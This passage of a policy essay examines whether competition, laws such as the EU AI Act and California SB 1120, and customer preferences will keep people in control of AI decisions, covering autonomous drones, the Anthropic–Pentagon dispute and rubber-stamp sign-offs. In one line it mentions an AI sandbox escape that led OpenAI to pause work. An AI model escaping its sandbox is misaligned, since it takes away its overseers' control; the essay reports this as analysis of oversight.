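The war in Ukraine shows how strong this pressure can be. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of Ukrainian drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. At the midpoints of these ranges, an army would need about 1.3 drones per hit instead of nearly seven.

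Few armies could ignore a fivefold difference. But a person can still choose the target before the drone flies the last stretch by itself, so this is mainly evidence of pressure to automate steering. Jamming also creates pressure to let the drone choose the target when it has to search an area that no signal reaches, or when the targets will have moved by the time it arrives.

### The US rule on human judgement

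The main US rule, the 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each shot, and the appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before the military fields them. Some defensive systems are exempt, including operator-supervised ones that protect bases and ships from sudden attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

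The rule thus relies on human judgement mainly when people decide to build, deploy and activate a weapon. This control is meaningful if commanders can predict what the weapon will do. Competition also threatens it less, because those decisions take months and a few weeks of review add little delay. The waiver is the weak point, since a government that is losing a war will see many needs as urgent.

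### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic asked the US government for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defence work.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). On October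 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

The dispute partly fits the competitive argument, because a supplier that insists on limits can lose business to one that doesn't, and other AI companies can now see that risk. But the dispute was about who may set limits on military AI. It doesn't show that the Pentagon wanted to remove people from decisions to use force, since a government could reject a supplier's conditions and still impose strict rules of its own.

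Anthropic's position also takes competition into account, since Amodei has said that democracies might need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first. If each side reasons this way, both could end up with weapons that neither wanted. It would also be hard to tell whether the other side had gone first, because a drone that waits for approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and the difference may be a software setting.

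### Agreements between rivals

An agreement can remove the pressure if it applies to every relevant competitor. Suppose two firms each choose whether to keep people involved in their decisions. The table shows one firm's profit in invented units, and the other firm's payoffs are the same.

| | Rival keeps people | Rival removes people |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps people | 8 | 3 |
| Firm removes people | 11 | 5 |

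Each firm earns more by removing people, whatever its rival does, so they each earn 5 when they could have earned 8 by keeping people. If they agreed to keep people and the fine for cheating were more than 3, neither would gain by cheating. If inspectors caught only one violation in four, the fine would have to be more than 12.

An agreement among rivals to keep people in control would be hard to inspect, because an inspector can confirm from a company's records that someone clicked "approve", but not that she had the time or knowledge to refuse. Competition could therefore erode effective control while the agreement preserved formal control. Rivals might avoid this problem by agreeing on things that are easier to observe, such as minimum review times or the capability limits that OpenAI has proposed.

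Rival states have agreed on human control where speed brings little benefit and mistakes could be catastrophic. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Nobody can easily verify that either country is complying, but neither has much reason to cheat. A similar promise about small drones would be much harder to keep, because each side would have a daily incentive to break it.

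Some companies also slow down without an agreement. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #197* that Amodei has described both proposals for legislation and steps that Anthropic took unilaterally, such as waiting 14 days before a new model helps to improve later ones. These steps suggest that competition leaves a leading company some room to slow down, though a company that is behind may feel it has less.

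Companies may also be late to notice that they have reached limits they set for themselves. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

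### When failures make supervision pay

Competition favours supervision if the failures of unsupervised systems cost firms enough. In the earlier example, a firm whose AI works three times as fast without the person should still keep her if she prevents more than $7.33 of damage per decision. OpenAI's pause after the sandbox escape in September shows that a failure can delay a company's work as well as cost it money.

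But rare failures may come too late to protect the careful firm. Suppose an unsupervised AI makes one mistake in a million decisions, and the mistake costs $8 million, or $8 per decision on average. A firm that removes its people then earns an average of 3 × $2 = $6 for every $8 its careful rival earns, so it does worse in the long run. Until the first mistake, though, it earns $30 for every $8 its rival earns. If it makes 3,000 decisions a day, it has a 58% chance of getting through the first six months without a mistake. By then the careful firm may have lost its customers or investors.

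Insurance would help, because an insurer could charge a reckless firm for the risk from the start. But the insurer would need to know how often such failures happen, and nobody has much data on new AI systems. War has no such insurance market, and a commander may accept a high risk of accidents if the alternative is defeat.

### What data would show people leaving or staying

For AI research, the most useful data would come from several companies repeating the measurement behind DeepMind's 88% figure every few months, using the same method. They should count separately the changes that a person designed, corrected, or only approved. They could also report who chose each experiment and how long the work waited for a person. If the share of human-designed changes fell while approvals stayed high, people would be moving from doing the work to approving it.

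Mowshowitz quotes a forecast by Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that research will plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. These dates may be too early, because the last parts of a job can be much harder to automate than the first. If people were still designing most of the important experiments at the end of 2027, that would count against both the forecast and the idea that competition removes people quickly.

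For war, the comparable figures are the share of strikes in which a person chose the specific target, and how often officials waive the review of autonomous weapons. A US law passed in December 2024 requires the Pentagon to report to Congress every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Those reports could show a trend in US policy, but rivals' practices would remain largely hidden.

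A fall in human involvement wouldn't by itself show that competition caused it, since organisations without rivals might also remove people once AI was good enough. A better test would compare organisations that use the same AI for similar work but face different levels of competition, such as a power company with a local monopoly and one that sells into a competitive market. If both removed people at the same rate, the better explanation would be that people were no longer worth their cost, and an agreement between rivals would do little to keep them on the team.

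## Will law and customers require a person?

Even under competition, a firm can't remove a person whom the law requires, and it has little reason to remove one whom customers will pay extra for. Either kind of demand could continue after people are no longer useful, as spectators' interest in human chess players has. But someone who signs whatever the software produces may satisfy both the law and the customer. The demand would then protect her job and perhaps her wages without protecting her authority.

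### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has a general rule on human oversight of "high-risk" AI, a category that includes systems for hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

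- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- stop it safely, for instance with a stop button.

The list covers much of what Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight. Being able to override and stop the system gives overseers causal power, and understanding it gives them epistemic access. The list is weakest on self-control, because overseers only have to be aware of automation bias. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reports that the bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check the system.

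Article 14 doesn't generally require anyone to approve a decision before it takes effect. It would let a bank's system refuse loans by itself while an employee monitored it and could reverse its refusals. However, EU data protection law separately restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing".

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can exempt the police and border authorities, even though their mistakes could lead to someone being detained. A second check also adds little if the same lookalikes fool both people. Green cites a study in which London police judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as the matches actually were.

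These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, they start on August 2, 2028. The law firm CMS says the delay came about because standards and guidance were late and national authorities were set up slowly.

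### California's rule on refusing medical care

In California, only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may decide whether care is medically necessary when a health insurer reviews a request for treatment. *California SB 1120* (2024), reproduced in the policy database AGORA, allows insurers to use AI in these reviews, but the software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. The professional must consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the individual circumstances.

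Four other states followed in 2025 with laws against using AI to deny care (Kansas Legislative Research Department, *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance*, 2026). *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) describes more this year. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz told KFF Health News that most of the state legislation he had seen requires a human to sign off on the AI's decision but doesn't specify what that means. States also can't regulate the "self-insured" plans that many employers use. The existing laws may not last, because the Trump administration has proposed a federal policy that would override many state AI laws (KFF, *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review*, 2026).

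A dispute over the insurer Cigna shows how little a sign-off may involve. Many states already required a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer could reject it for medical reasons. ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total, while five minutes per case would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full time over those two months.

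In Becker's *Cigna sued following ProPublica report on unreviewed batches of denied claims*, a Cigna spokesperson said the press had "grossly mischaracterized" a simple tool for speeding up payments to physicians. According to Healthcare Dive, the tool doesn't use AI to review claims. It flags mismatches between a patient's diagnosis and the tests and procedures Cigna accepts for it, so the case is evidence about sign-off rules, not about AI. Nobody can consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds, so California's rule seems to forbid reviews that short, but a regulator would have to check how long reviews took to find them.

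### False security and misplaced blame

Green argues that oversight rules can do harm even when everyone obeys them. He surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, including 23 proposed or enacted laws, and found that those calling for "meaningful" oversight don't define it. Lawmakers who distrust an algorithm may accept it because the rules require a person to oversee it, even if that person can't correct its mistakes and so doesn't make it safer.

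Green's main legal example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld the defendant's sentence on the grounds that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that there is no reason to use the scores if they never change a sentence, and that if they do, the court should have examined whether they were accurate and fair enough. Judges' discretion was also a doubtful safeguard, because judges in several places have often overruled recommendations to release defendants, and have treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

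Green proposes that before a government agency uses an algorithm, it should justify the decision in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then obtain public review and approval. Much of his evidence concerns systems far weaker than today's, and an agency might be able to justify using a system without a human overseer if it clearly outperforms the agency's staff. But his proposal suits strong AI better than requiring a person to approve each decision, because an agency can test whether its staff improve the results without anyone following the AI's reasoning in each case.

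The person in the loop may also take the blame for failures she had little power to prevent. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares her to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that she protects the technology and the people responsible for it. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver was monitoring it from behind the wheel. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

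Elish finds the same pattern in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing, but the reactor was losing its coolant through a jammed valve. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but the control room gave them misleading information, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the pipe that set it off.

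Responsibility can shift this way even when senior officials know about the fault. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Green points out that the chief had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective should have investigated properly, but he hadn't chosen the system.

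### Appeals and redress

Removing the person from a decision could make mistakes harder to challenge. When a California insurer refuses care, it must give the patient its reasons, the criteria it used and instructions for filing a grievance. Its written notice to the treating doctor must also include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for the refusal. Having to defend refusals to other doctors gives that professional some reason to read the patient's file before deciding.

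However, naming a person is of little use if nobody can correct mistakes. Monahan (2026), in *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials*, reviews an article by law professor Jennifer Oliva on ERISA, the federal law that governs most private employers' health plans. ERISA offers patients limited remedies and overrides much state law, so they may struggle to get care that their plan should cover.

The person who hears an appeal needn't be the one who made the original decision. Colorado has passed a law guaranteeing a right to appeal health care decisions made by AI, according to the National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform*. Reserving people for appeals may use their time better. Suppose 500 of an insurer's 10,000 refusals are wrong. In about 167 hours, its doctors could spend either one minute on every refusal or ten minutes on each of 1,000 appeals.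 The quick look would help 50 patients if it corrected 10% of the wrong refusals, while the careful review would help 160 if 200 of the wrongly refused patients appealed and it corrected 80% of their cases.

But if only 25 of these patients appeal, the appeal system helps only 20. Patients who are very ill or don't understand the letter may be the least likely to appeal, and the insurer saves money when they don't. An appeal system protects them only if it is easy to use, or if someone also checks a sample of the refusals nobody challenged.

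### When do people prefer a person?

Customers' preferences could keep people employed without any law. In experiments, the preference for a person varies a great deal with the situation.

In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel studied 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Of those who had the choice, 78% picked the AI. AI interviews led to 12% more job offers and 17% higher retention after 30 days, although professional recruiters had expected worse results. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, so applicants were choosing only their interviewer.

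People seem warier of AI when they read medical advice. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Moritz Reis, Florian Reis and Wilfried Kunde, 2024) reports two experiments with 2,280 participants in total. Everyone saw the same answers to patients' questions, but some were told the answers came from a physician, some from an AI, and some from a physician using AI. Participants rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when they believed AI was involved, even with a physician, and were less willing to follow it. Adding a doctor may therefore not reassure patients who distrust the AI. But the participants were judging imaginary cases, and someone in pain at midnight might accept advice from an AI because it is available immediately.

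In an older field experiment, *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to sales calls from chatbots or human workers. Chatbots that didn't disclose that they were chatbots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Telling customers at the start that the caller was a chatbot cut purchases by more than 79.7%. These customers hadn't asked for the call and lost little by hanging up, while the job applicants had something to gain by talking. The result also suggests that much of the demand for a person depends on customers knowing when they are dealing with a chatbot.

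### Call centres and driverless taxis

Employment figures are less direct evidence of what customers will accept. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reports that the number of call centre workers worldwide is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The number has fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, after no year-on-year falls in the previous 62. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots.

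The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), however, reports that the contact centre and business process industry in the Philippines added about 60,000 workers in 2025, to reach 1.68 million. That is growth of about 3.7%. Some of the work may have moved there from richer countries. The Philippine total may also include work that Revelio doesn't count, so both figures can be right.

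Neither figure is much evidence of what customers prefer, because the company usually decides who answers the phone. The Straits Times cites a study in which AI assistance helped support workers resolve 15% more problems per hour. With that gain, a company could handle the same number of problems with 13% fewer workers, even if every customer still spoke to a person. Cheaper service could also create jobs by bringing in more business.

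Taxi passengers in San Francisco can choose whether to have a human driver, and many have paid more to travel without one. When the price-comparison company Obi examined fares there in spring 2025, the average Waymo ride cost $20.43, compared with $15.58 for Uber and $14.44 for Lyft. Yet in a survey by the American Automobile Association that year, only 13% of US drivers said they would trust a self-driving vehicle to carry them.

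The survey is consistent with the fares, because Waymo can fill 3,000 cars with the minority who trust them, and some riders may be paying for novelty or privacy. But opinions people give before trying a service are a poor guide to how many jobs their preferences will protect.

### A conference that asks authors to understand their papers

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now requires human understanding of a paper even when AI does much of the research. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* argues that AI lets people write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. The conference exists partly so that researchers can learn from one another, and they can learn little from an author who can't answer basic questions.

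Authors submitting to STOC 2027 may use AI if they disclose any substantive use, but all listed authors must be human and take responsibility for the paper. Nobody may submit more than five papers. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require at least one author to appear on camera and explain the work for 20 to 30 minutes. AI may help with the slides but may not give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

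The video doesn't affect whether a theorem is true, so this demand for people doesn't rest on better results. It is also an imperfect test, because an author could rehearse an explanation that an AI wrote, and viewers can't interrupt a recording to ask a question. The public list has 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. At 25 minutes each, the videos would take almost 700 hours to watch, or about seven hours per person if the 99 committee members divided them up.

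The organisers call the rules an experiment. The rules protect the author's role in understanding and answering for a result, but she may have had little say in how the AI reached it. Reviewers keep more authority, since the organisers let them use AI to help check a paper but expect them to evaluate it themselves. People still decide what the conference accepts.

### Authority or presence

A legal or commercial requirement to involve a person can leave her with a great deal of power or almost none, depending on what she must be able to do.

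| Demand | What the person must be able to do | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Law that requires only a sign-off | Sign | Presence |
| California's rule on refusing care | Consider the case and approve care the AI would refuse | Authority, if regulators enforce a proper review |
| Right of appeal to a person | Reverse the decision | Authority over the cases that people appeal |
| Customers who want a human voice | Talk to them | Presence |
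| STOC's video rule | Explain the work | Understanding and responsibility |

A regulator can't tell whether a person has real authority over an AI or is merely present from how often she overrules it alone. Green notes that some official guidance treats a decision as fully automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. But if an AI is right 99% of the time, a perfect overseer would overrule it in only 1% of cases, and a 5% quota would force her to overrule correct decisions. Regulators would learn more from how long an overseer spends on each case, whether she catches planted errors, and whether her employer penalises her for disagreeing with the AI.

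Customers could also demand human authority over decisions, but they would have to ask for more than a person to talk to. An airline agent has effective control over rebooking a stranded passenger if the agent can override the system's recommendation rather than only read it out. The passenger may not find out whether the agent has this authority until she asks for an exception.
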